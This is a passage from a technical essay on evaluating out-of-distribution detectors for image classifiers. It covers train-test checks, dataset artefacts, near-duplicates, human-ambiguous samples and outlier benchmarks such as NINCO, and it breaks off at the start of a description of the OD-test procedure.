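A domain classifier can also succeed because of differences no user cares about. Liu and He trained one to tell which of three large web collections a photograph came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, while 20 volunteers averaged 45.4%. Accuracy stayed high when Liu and He blurred the photographs or added noise, so they concluded that the network wasn't relying mainly on low-level traces such as compression.

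Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The images in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them to one standard size leaves faint traces of the original. They trained three networks on the same task and showed each one 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every photograph before enlarging it to the standard size, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

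The extra shrinking also removes detail, so the drop overstates the effect of resizing traces. And 70% is still far above the 33% expected from guessing. The traces probably explain much of the original result, but there is no reason to think they explain all of it.

The same thing could happen within one dataset if its publishers compressed or resized the test images differently from the training images. The detector would then flag test images because of that difference. Processing both sets the same way from the original files would fix this, but retraining wouldn't.

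### Membership signals that came from the texts

Researchers who study membership inference in language models have had the same problem in reverse, mistaking differences between texts for evidence of training. To test an attack, they need texts that the model has never trained on, called non-members. Many large training sets come without a test set, so researchers collected their own non-members afterwards. For example, the WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

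Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote attacks that never consult the language model. On WikiMIA they began by looking for dates and calling a text a member if it mentioned none from 2023 or later. This identified 52.3% of the members at an error rate of 5%, which was already better than the best published attack. A simple classifier that looked at which words each text contained did better still. They repeated the exercise on seven other benchmarks and won every time. These are four of the eight results:

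| Benchmark | Error rate | Members found by the best attack using the model | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from two consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last three benchmarks were designed to avoid such differences. The Gutenberg benchmark includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but its members were added to the Gutenberg website before February 2019 and its non-members afterward. In between, the site changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, the non-members' English captions came from a translation program, so they lack certain unusual characters that occur in the members' captions. Even a one-month gap left differences. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as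 likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a particular conference template.

Matching a new dataset to an existing one is evidently difficult, including for images. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) finds that a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10 doesn't follow the original's distribution.

Das and colleagues show that the benchmarks can't show whether the published attacks learned anything from the models, because someone could get the same scores or better without a model. They recommend using models whose developers divided the data at random. The two 2026 experiments described in the previous section used random division, and the plain loss had AUROCs between 0.506 and 0.519, compared with 0.839 for the best published attack on WikiMIA. The attacks and models were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop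 is what one would expect if dates had supplied most of the signal.

A domain classifier that uses only the inputs plays the same role in the train-test check as a blind attack. If it can separate the training set from the test set on samples held out from its own training, the two sets differ, and that difference may explain a failed check.

### Near-duplicates make the check easier to pass

Training and test sets can also be too similar. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for duplicates in the CIFAR datasets. They trained a network on each training set, used its features to find the closest training image for every test image, and inspected the pairs by eye, closest first. Among the 10,000 images in each test set, they found 286 duplicates of training images for CIFAR-10 and 891 for CIFAR-100. Most of the pairs were the same photograph with a small change in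 colour, position or scale. They cite other researchers' estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, so the count probably depends on how similar two images must be to be considered duplicates.

One classifier had an error rate of 0% on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images and 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. The classifier handled the duplicates almost as if it had trained on them, and an OOD detector will probably do the same.

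The effect on the check is easy to estimate. If a share q of the test images score like training images, and the AUROC for the other test images is a, then the AUROC for the whole test set is

(1 − q)a + q/2.

For CIFAR-100, q is about 0.09, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 would get 0.64. The problem becomes serious when duplicates are common. If someone splits the frames of a video at random, nearly every test frame has a close match in the training set, and even a detector that has memorised its training data may get an AUROC near 0.5.

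Near-duplicates don't always matter much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed test images that nearly matched images in the large dataset used to train the network before it learned the task, and found that accuracy barely changed on several image-recognition tasks. But many detectors use pre-trained networks, and a detector's owner may not know whether the pre-training data included the test images. If it did, the test set isn't fully held out, and a pass is less informative.

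Barz and Denzler also published ciFAIR, a version of the CIFAR test sets that replaces the duplicates with new images. For the train-test check, dropping the duplicates without replacing them is safer, because people chose the new images by hand ten years after the originals, and that choice could introduce another small difference between the training and test sets.

### A random resplit to separate the causes

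Retraining the model once on a random part of the data separates the effect of training from a difference between the published sets.

1. Set the published test set aside and call it O.
2. Pool all the remaining data, including any validation samples, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Divide the pool at random into a training part T and two held-out parts, A and B. For CIFAR-10, these could have 30,000, 10,000 and 10,000 images. If training needs a validation set, take a further part for it.
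4. Train the model from scratch on T, and fit the detector to T as well.
5. Score all four parts with the same code. Compute the AUROC for T against A, for A against B and for A against O, with the first part as "in" each time.

Chance decided which samples went into T and which into A, so only training can make their scores differ systematically. The model has trained on neither A nor O, so a gap between their scores must come from a difference in the data. A and B are both untrained-on and come from the same distribution, so their AUROC shows whether the procedure itself works. With 10,000 images in each, it should lie between about 0.492 and 0.508 in 95% of cases.

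| T against A | A against B | A against O | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | The score shows no gap of either kind |
| above 0.5 | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | The detector has fitted its training samples |
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | far from 0.5 | The published sets differ |
| above 0.5 | near 0.5 | far from 0.5 | Both |
| any value | far from 0.5 | any value | An error in the code or a split that wasn't random |

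If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two gaps can be added. Suppose the AUROC is 0.56 for T against A and 0.53 for A against O. These correspond to shifts of 0.21 and 0.11 standard deviations, so the mean score of O is 0.32 standard deviations above that of T, and the AUROC for T against O is about 0.59. About two thirds of the gap between T and O then comes from training.

The gaps can also cancel. If the test images happen to be unusually clean, the AUROC for A against O might be 0.44, which combines with 0.56 for T against A to give 0.5 for T against O. The detector would then pass the ordinary train-test check even though it had fitted its training samples, and only the resplit would show this fitting.

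Retraining on fewer samples may widen the gap between T and A, so the result is only a guide to the original model. If the original model's validation set was a random part of the published training set, one can avoid retraining by comparing the validation scores with the published test set's scores, as in the comparison of thresholds described earlier. The validation scores may look slightly too good if the developers used them to choose between models, but this effect is usually much smaller than the effect of training on the samples.

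Kelcey pooled the published test set with everything else, which also isolates the effect of training but hides whether the published sets differed to begin with. Recording where each image came from solves this, because one can then compare the images in A from the published training set with those from the published test set.

Data that come in groups need to be split more carefully. If someone splits MNIST at random by image, the same people's digits end up in T, A and B, and the comparison of T with A covers only new digits from writers already in T. A detector for a bank or post office will mostly receive digits from writers who are not in T. Yadav and Bottou recovered the writer of each digit, so one can instead assign all of a writer's digits to T, A or B. For the skin clinic, the equivalent is to keep all photographs of one patient in the same set.

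In a split by writer, A against B will vary more widely around 0.5 than the formula for independent images predicts, because each part contains only a few hundred people. Repeating the split many times shows the size of this spread. T against A then reflects the difference between familiar and unfamiliar handwriting as well as the memory of particular images. For MNIST, the useful comparison is between A against O and the usual spread of A against B, with the same number of writers in each part. If A against O falls within that spread, the slanted sixes and crossed sevens are no more than ordinary variation between groups of writers.

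## When people also find the flagged samples hard

Even a detector with the intended false alarm rate flags some ordinary samples. Some of these flags can fairly be defended on the grounds that people can't classify the images either. For example, a digit could be a 4 or a 9, or a photograph could be little more than a brown smudge. People often make this defence by showing a few such images, but it usually applies to far fewer flags than readers would assume from those examples.

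### Five kinds of flagged sample

| Kind | Example | Can people classify it? | Does it come from the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A badly drawn digit that is probably a 5 | Not reliably | Yes |
| Mislabelled | A clear photograph of a cat that the dataset lists as a dog | Yes, but their answer differs from the dataset's | Yes |
| Rare but clear | An aeroplane seen from its own cockpit, looking out over the nose | Yes | Yes |
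| Hard only for the model | A frog that people recognise and the classifier calls a ship | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign | A red pepper, for a classifier that knows apples but not peppers | Yes, but none of the classes fits | No |

The digit and the cockpit view are real images from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The pepper comes from *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Liang et al. trained a classifier on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as out-of-distribution data. The classifier's outputs for the pepper were similar to those for an apple, but any person can see that it is a pepper. People can therefore find an out-of-distribution image easy, and they can also find an in-distribution image hard.

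The kinds can overlap. A classifier may well get the cockpit view wrong, for example, because it has trained on so few like it.

People's difficulty with a sample justifies a flag only if the image is ambiguous, not if it is merely mislabeled. The detector scores the image without using its test label, so flagging a clear photograph of a cat is a false alarm even if the photograph is labeled "dog." Wrong labels matter only when measuring the classifier's error rate, because some of its correct answers are then counted as mistakes.

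### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The flagged sample is in the test set.
2. People can't classify it reliably.
3. A detector should flag any sample that nobody can classify reliably.
4. Therefore the flag is right.

The premise that the sample is in the test set is easy to verify, but it is evidence against the flag, because being in the matched test set is the main reason to think a sample is in-distribution.

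There are exceptions, such as the images Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its categories. A user would want a detector to flag those, but people may have no trouble saying what they show, so the defence for flagging them is different from the defence that people also find the samples hard.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, raise a more radical doubt about whether test samples are in-distribution. They cite a finding that test images are practically never weighted averages of training images, and infer that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Requiring a sample to be such an average is too strict, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every new draw from the training distribution would fail. The requirement would exclude almost the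 whole test set, including the images that the classifier gets right.

The other two premises need more support. It takes experiments to find out whether people can classify the flagged samples, and whether a detector should flag samples that people can't classify depends on what the detector is for.

### How many test images people find hard

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. A program first picked out the images whose official label fitted poorly with a classifier's predictions. Five people then looked at each image and said whether they saw the official label, the program's alternative, both or neither. If at least three of the five saw the official label alone, it stood. These are the results for four image datasets (for ImageNet they used the validation set):

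| Dataset | Test images | Picked by the program | Official label stood | Majority for the alternative | No majority | Both labels | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 85 | 10 | 2 | – | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 221 | 18 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 210 | 20 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 598 | 597 | 293 |

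The images without a majority are the closest match to "ambiguous". CIFAR-10 had 32 of them, or 0.3% of the test set. A detector that flags 5% of the test set flags 500 images, so even if it flagged all 32, ambiguity would explain only 6% of its flags. The true number is probably higher, because people checked only the images that the program selected.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) is a much larger study that covers every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. It collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. Each person chose among the ten classes for 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check attention. The researchers published the results as the CIFAR-10H dataset. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more often. Human difficulty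 is therefore a better excuse for a detector's flags on CIFAR-10 than it would be on sharp photographs of the same objects.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses these judgments to score how poorly each image's official label matches people's answers. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The rest could still include many fairly clear images, because 0.1 is a low cut-off.

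Depending on the definition, 0.3% or nearly 20% of the images in the same test set could count as "hard". A developer who picks the definition after seeing which images the detector flagged can excuse anywhere from almost none of the flags to almost all of them.

### Whether people and models struggle with the same images

The program's picks in the table are images whose official label conflicts with a classifier's predictions. In CIFAR-10, people upheld the official label for 80% of them, which suggests that the classifier was usually wrong. In ImageNet, they upheld it for only 46%. But these people had an easier task than the classifier, because they only had to compare two suggested labels, with clear examples of both on the screen. They upheld the label of the badly drawn 5.

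In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the original source, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points. To check whether they had accidentally chosen harder images, they took roughly the hardest 5% of each test set, measured by how many classifiers got each image wrong. Nine graduate students labelled these 500 original and 115 new images in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

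The students averaged 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. So the new images weren't noticeably harder for people, although classifiers scored lower on them. Recht and colleagues also judged that all the new images that every classifier had missed were recognisable. They admit that they may have been biased because they had chosen the images themselves.

The same experiment partly supports the defence, because people's 77% accuracy is far from perfect. If people always got clear images right and were right half the time on ambiguous ones, about 46% of the original images in this group would have to be ambiguous. This estimate is crude and comes from a study its authors call preliminary, but it suggests that many of the images that are hardest for classifiers are also hard for people.

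The ImageNet part of the study points the same way. Recht and colleagues showed people grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select those that showed a given class. They then built three test sets of 10,000 correctly labelled images, which differed in how often people had selected the images:

| Average share of people who selected the image | Classifiers' average accuracy, compared with the original validation set |
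|---|---|
| 93% | 2.1 points higher |
| 85% | 3.2 points lower |
| 73% | 11.8 points lower |

Better classifiers may also strengthen the defence. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, as classifiers become more accurate on CIFAR-10, the images they still get wrong are increasingly ones that people disagree about.

All these results concern images that classifiers get wrong, and a detector may flag different ones. Liang and colleagues measured how far the two groups coincide for their detector, ODIN. It divides the logits by a large number before the softmax and slightly adjusts each image to raise the classifier's confidence. They set the threshold so that 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images passed. The classifier was right on up to 98.5% of the images that passed and about 82% of the flagged ones. In a test set of 10,000, that works out as follows:

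| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 images that pass | 7,880 | 120 |
| 2,000 flagged images | 1,640 | 360 |

The classifier's error rate is twelve times as high on flagged images as on images that pass, so the flags are clearly related to difficulty for the classifier. But it still classifies more than four fifths of the flagged images correctly. Some of those may be ambiguous images where its answer happened to match the dataset's label, so this table can't show how many flagged images are hard for people.

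Some high OOD scores have little to do with difficulty. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the detectors ViM and ReAct scored the photograph as more in-distribution than 99% of a set of OOD images. After the zoom, that figure fell to about 61%.

One ostrich is weak evidence, but they also tested nine detectors, and all nine usually gave higher OOD scores to sketches of familiar ImageNet objects than to photographs of unfamiliar ones. The sketches differ from the training photographs, so flagging them isn't necessarily wrong. But a detector this sensitive to style may also flag an ordinary test photograph for its framing or lighting, even when people recognize its subject easily.

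### Catching errors instead of finding foreign inputs

Requiring a detector to flag any sample that people can't classify reliably changes its task. An ambiguous 5 from the test set still comes from the training distribution, so flagging it makes sense only if the aim is to predict the classifier's errors.

Some researchers, including Guérin and colleagues, argue that detectors should have aimed to catch wrong answers all along, because users want protection from them whatever the cause. It is also easier to tell whether an answer is wrong than whether an image is out-of-distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show at what point the images became out-of-distribution.

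They also worked out how well a perfect out-of-distribution detector would do. Because it would flag every foreign image and no ordinary one, it would miss all of the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. In most of their 18 tests with images from new classes, these mistakes made up more than 7% of all errors.

The loss could be much larger in practice, because foreign images are more common in benchmarks. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign and the classifier gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong. It then makes 100 unavoidable errors on foreign inputs and 495 errors on ordinary ones. The perfect detector misses those 495, which are 83% of the total.

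Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) similarly propose in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that a detector should reject an image if the classifier's answer differs from what a human would expect, and accept it otherwise. In practice, they use the dataset's label as the human expectation. If an ambiguous digit is labelled 9 and the classifier answers 9, the detector should accept it, however much people disagree about the digit. So despite the paper's title, the proposal doesn't support defending a detector's flags on the grounds that people also find the flagged samples hard.

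The choice of aim can change which detector looks best. Zhu and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, using the version of FPR95 that counts foreign images passed by the detector. The softmax score was 27.5% worse when all validation images counted as in-distribution and 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did. This is probably because the softmax method gives misclassified images high OOD scores. Letting most of those images pass requires a high threshold, which also lets many foreign images pass.

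A small example shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose three correctly classified images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a misclassified one scores 0.7, and two foreign images score 0.5 and 0.8. If the aim is to find foreign images, the foreign image scores higher in 7 of 8 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. If the aim is to find errors, the misclassified image joins the foreign images in the "out" set, and the AUROC is 1. If the misclassified image scored 0.25 instead, the AUROC for foreign images would rise to 1 and the AUROC for errors would fall to 0.89.

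Yang and colleagues found that real detectors had improved in much this way. They built a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that aren't in ImageNet's standard thousand, removing doubtful cases such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins. They then tested detectors on 13 networks. The table compares the maximum softmax probability with Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit without converting it to a probability:

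| Detector | AUROC for finding new classes | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |

Max-Logit ranked the foreign images almost exactly as the softmax score did, but it flagged slightly more correctly classified images. It did slightly better on new classes because it gave lower OOD scores to ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

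Yang and colleagues call this the opposite of what a user would want for catching failures. But it is an improvement for someone who wants to find only foreign inputs, since a misclassified ostrich is still in-distribution. They point out that finding new classes is useful in its own right, for example in systems that learn new categories over time.

Keeping the two aims apart also helps in practice. A skin clinic should retake a photograph of a mole if it is too blurred to judge, but a sharper picture won't help if the lesion is of a kind outside the classifier's seven classes. If the detector raises the same flag in both cases, the doctor has to work out which one applies.

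A developer who uses the detector to catch errors has to count a flag on a correctly classified image as a false alarm. In the ODIN example, that makes 1,640 of the 2,000 flags false alarms, compared with all 2,000 if the aim is to find foreign images.

The train-test check also has to be read differently for a detector that predicts the classifier's errors, because the check then mostly measures how much better the classifier does on images it trained on. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images (0.25%) and about 6.3% of the test images. A perfect error detector would flag exactly those images, so it would flag test images 25 times as often as training images and have an AUROC of 0.53 on the check.

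### When a benchmark counts hard samples as foreign

The distinction is even less clear for models that combine vision and language. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that the usual definition of out-of-distribution doesn't work for these models, because nobody can list the categories in their training data. The benchmark uses ordinary photographs, including street scenes, and counts an object as out-of-distribution if it is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. Two models that measure how well a caption fits an image are used to find such objects. An object qualifies if its category gets a low score or if another category scores higher.

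About 18,000 of the benchmark's questions are about objects that both models picked out, and another 22,000 are about objects that only one did. Most of the larger models tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the first group than on questions about ordinary objects.

This is a useful collection of objects that models overlook, and missing a pedestrian is dangerous however the example is classified. But the selection starts from the failures of two models, so the lower accuracy of the others mainly shows that models share weaknesses. Lin and colleagues also report that closely matching examples are very scarce in the training data of open models, which is better evidence that the objects are unfamiliar. Still, many of the objects come from common categories and would count here as rare but clear, or as hard only for the model. A detector that flagged them in a matched test set would still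 be raising false alarms.

### Why a few examples prove little

Suppose a detector flags 5% of a test set of 10,000 images, and 1% of the images are ambiguous. That makes 500 flagged images and 100 ambiguous ones. Even if the detector flags every ambiguous image, ambiguity can explain only 100 of the 500 flags, or 20%. If the detector flags only 40 of the ambiguous images, ambiguity can explain 8% of the flags.

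The share of flagged images that are ambiguous can't exceed the share of all test images that are ambiguous divided by the share that are flagged. This limit is useful only when flagged images are more common than ambiguous ones. If each group makes up 1% of the test set, the limit is 100%, and only inspecting the flagged images can show how many are ambiguous.

A few chosen examples aren't enough to show that people find the flagged images hard. A detector that flagged 500 images at random would still include about five of the 100 ambiguous ones, enough to fill a figure in a paper. Also, someone who knows that a detector flagged an image will look for something wrong with it, and most small photographs have a blurred edge or an odd shadow.

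### A blind labelling test

A fair test asks people to label flagged and unflagged images without knowing which is which.

1. Choose the threshold and define "ambiguous" before anyone looks at the images. For example, an image could count as ambiguous if fewer than 80% of people choose the same label.
2. Draw 200 flagged and 200 unflagged test images at random, with the same mix of classes in both groups.
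3. Shuffle them together and hide the OOD scores, the official labels and the classifier's answers.
4. Ask people who had no part in building the dataset or the detector to label every image. Include "none of these" among the options, so that they can report a foreign image.
5. Compare the share of ambiguous images in the two groups.

Suppose 30 of 200 flagged images (15%) turn out to be ambiguous, compared with 4 of 200 unflagged ones (2%). The difference is 13 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7, so the detector does respond to something that people also find hard. But the other 85% of the flagged images are not ambiguous. If the detector flagged 5% of the test set, removing the flags on ambiguous images lowers the false alarm rate only to about 4.25%. A developer could truthfully report that flagged images are more than seven times as likely to be ambiguous as unflagged ones,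 and a reader might not realise that ambiguity leaves most of the flags unexplained.

Each image needs a fair number of labellers. If 90% of people would agree on an image's label, a panel of ten will wrongly classify the image as ambiguous about 7% of the time, and a panel of 50 will do so about 1% of the time. If truly ambiguous images make up 1% of the test set, a small panel's mistakes could easily outnumber them.

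For CIFAR-10, most of this work has already been done. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, people labelled every test image without knowing what any detector would flag, so a developer can look up the flagged images in CIFAR-10H. The main limitation is that people had to choose one of the ten classes, so their labels can't directly identify foreign images.

The same dataset can help a developer who wants the detector to flag samples that people find hard. Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers don't reproduce people's uncertainty. Training classifiers on the full spread of human answers instead of a single label made them much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, so a score based on confidence should be better at identifying errors.

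### Why hard samples can't explain most of a train-test gap

A flag may be excusable if people also find the sample hard, but that does little to explain why a detector fails the train-test check. If the training and test sets come from the same distribution, ambiguous samples are about equally common in both. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they applied their selection procedure to training and validation data. The hard samples from the two sources differed no more than random subsets of the hard training samples differed from each other.

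Suppose a threshold flags 5% of the training samples and 11% of the test samples, as in the estimate for Glow with the complexity score, and 1% of each set is ambiguous. If the detector flags all the ambiguous samples, they add one percentage point to both rates and don't contribute to the six-point difference between them.

Ambiguous samples can contribute to the difference if the detector has fitted the ones it trained on and no longer flags them. But even if it flagged every ambiguous test sample and no ambiguous training sample, that would explain only one of the six points. Human difficulty could explain the rest only if the test set had many more ambiguous samples than the training set, in which case the two sets would not be alike. Adding randomly chosen training images to the blind test would show whether the training set has fewer ambiguous samples. CIFAR-10H can't show this because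 it covers only the test set.

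## What a pass does not show

A detector can get an AUROC of 0.50 on the train-test check, have its two histograms coincide, and flag 5% of new photographs of ordinary lesions, as intended, yet fail to flag any photograph of a carpet. The check uses only samples that are supposed to come from the training distribution, so the detector's scores on other inputs don't affect the result.

### Useless detectors that pass

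A detector that ignores its input and returns a random number between 0 and 1 passes the check. Training and test samples get scores from the same distribution, and a threshold of 0.95 flags 5% of each. But the detector also misses 95% of the carpets. A detector that scores every input 0 never flags anything, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every pair of samples ties.

Some scores that depend on the image also pass. An image's compressed size doesn't depend on the training set, so with a random split it should have no train-test gap. Yet it usually ranked house numbers as more in-distribution than the actual in-distribution images, with an AUROC of 0.077.

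A developer who only tries to bring the check's AUROC closer to 0.5 can make a detector worse. For example, Glow with the complexity score had an AUROC of 0.618 on the check and 0.950 for house numbers. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, adding random noise with the same spread as the score would lower these figures to about 0.58 and 0.88.

Passing is not sufficient to show that a detector works well, and it is not strictly necessary either. A detector with a small train-test gap can fail and still work well if its threshold is set using held-out samples.

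Nalisnick and colleagues came across a real detector that flags almost nothing, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the likelihoods in a batch with those of the training images. In their typicality experiments with batches of two, it rejected almost no batches, whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution, for any of the six models on which they compared it with other tests. On the Glow model trained on house numbers, the typicality test caught 98% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test probably failed because the batches were so small. Under a common approximate formula, even the most extreme pair possible has a p-value of 0.011, just above their 1% cut-off.

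A detector can also be blind to one kind of outlier and very good at another. One of their comparison methods uses the fact that Glow converts each image into a point that should resemble a draw from a normal distribution. It flags a batch if the points lie at an unusual distance from the centre. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images, the results were:

| Batch size | Ordinary clothing flagged | Letters flagged | Handwritten digits flagged |
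|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 96% | 0% |
| 10 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 3% | 100% | 0% |

The false alarm rates are close to the 1% target in every row, but the detector would look excellent if tested only on letters and worthless if tested only on digits.

### Equal ranking, different spread

Two sets of scores can differ in spread and still give an AUROC of 0.5, as the earlier example with three scores in each set showed. Some statistical tests also fail to detect this difference. Suppose 1,000 training scores are spread evenly between 4 and 6, and 1,000 test scores between 2 and 8. Both sets are centred on 5, so the AUROC is 0.5, but a threshold of 5.9 flags 5% of the training samples and 35% of the test samples.

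A t-test wouldn't detect this difference, because it compares averages and both averages are 5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would, because it compares the share of each set that falls below each score and uses the largest gap. Here, a third of the test samples and none of the training samples fall below 4, so the gap is 0.33. With 1,000 samples in each set, a gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

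The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in the tails, where users set their thresholds. If the two sets are identical except that 1% of the held-out samples have extremely high scores, the test statistic is only about 0.01, and the test will usually miss the difference. A threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate would then produce a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the target. Counting the held-out samples that exceed the threshold would reveal this problem.

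### A model that finds CIFAR images more typical than faces

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the celebrity portraits of CelebA and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The likelihood histograms all peaked at nearly the same value. A detector passes the train-test check when the likelihoods of training and test faces overlap, but here the likelihoods of the CIFAR images of animals and vehicles overlapped with them too.

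The typicality test scores a batch by how far its average negative log-likelihood is from the training set's average. The CIFAR images as a whole had a smaller distance than CelebA's own test set. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the distance is 0.01 for CIFAR and 0.03 for the test faces. A threshold of 0.02 flags the faces and accepts the CIFAR images, and any threshold low enough to flag the CIFAR images also flags the faces. Flagging batches that are too close to the average wouldn't help either, because that rule would flag the training set as a whole, whose distance is exactly zero.

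Larger batches usually make outliers easier to detect, but only if the outliers' average differs from that of ordinary inputs. In this case, a larger batch would make the wrong decision more certain.

The problem depends on both the model and the data. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder separated CelebA from CIFAR somewhat better. But PixelCNN had its own blind spot when trained on clothing. The typicality test then flagged 5% of ordinary batches of 25 and only 1% of batches of letters. A developer can't find such a blind spot without scoring some outliers.

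### Images that any detector should flag

Synthetic outliers are the easiest to test. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) presents 17 sets of simple artificial images for detectors trained on ImageNet, including plain black, white and grey ones. The paper calls these sets unit tests, after the small tests that programmers write for single functions. Each set has 400 images, with the sizes and file formats of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and a detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the artificial images.

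A covered lens or broken camera could easily produce a black image, and people have no trouble seeing that it shows nothing. Several detectors nevertheless accepted every one. The table gives the share of images missed, for a vision transformer that its developers had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained only on the standard thousand classes:

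| Classifier | Detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Maximum softmax probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Maximum softmax probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two detectors that failed here are among the better ones on real photographs. ViM, Mahalanobis and a variant of Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. The plain softmax baseline caught every image in this table, though it is often weaker on photographs. An average over many outlier sets would hide a complete failure on black images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately.

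### "Out" sets full of familiar objects

Harder tests need real photographs, and it is surprisingly difficult to collect photographs that contain none of ImageNet's thousand classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen popular "out" sets. They counted an image as in-distribution if a known class appeared anywhere in it, even in the background. These are some of the shares they found:

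| "Out" set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenery) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the category names. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases, a known object happens to be in the picture, such as oranges behind a bat.

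A contaminated set lowers every detector's score, and it lowers the scores of good detectors most. Suppose a perfect detector accepts 95% of familiar images and flags everything else. On Species, it would appear to miss 54% of the outliers, because it would correctly accept nearly all the images that contain a known class. If those images score like ordinary test images, its AUROC would be about 0.72 instead of 1. A weaker classifier that failed to recognise the oranges would be less confident, so its detector would flag the picture, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

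The remedy was NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at each image and removed any that showed, or might show, an object from the thousand known classes. They used a classifier's five best guesses to remind them of those classes.

Even on the clean set, the best combination tested, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distances, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to mistake for sea lions. It missed 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts, which it often confused with bagels. Most people also find the fur seals hard to identify, but not the doughnuts. A classifier with fur seals among its classes recognised 92% of them, so the photographs contain enough information to tell them apart. Reporting the share missed for each class lets users judge whether the failures matter for their application, since a detector that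 can't tell doughnuts from bagels may be good enough for a wildlife camera but not for a bakery.

### Tuning on one kind of outlier

As mentioned at the start, a detector tuned on outliers from one dataset may only have learned to recognise that dataset. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets to find out. They call it OD-test:

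1. Fit the detector to the training part of an in-distribution dataset.
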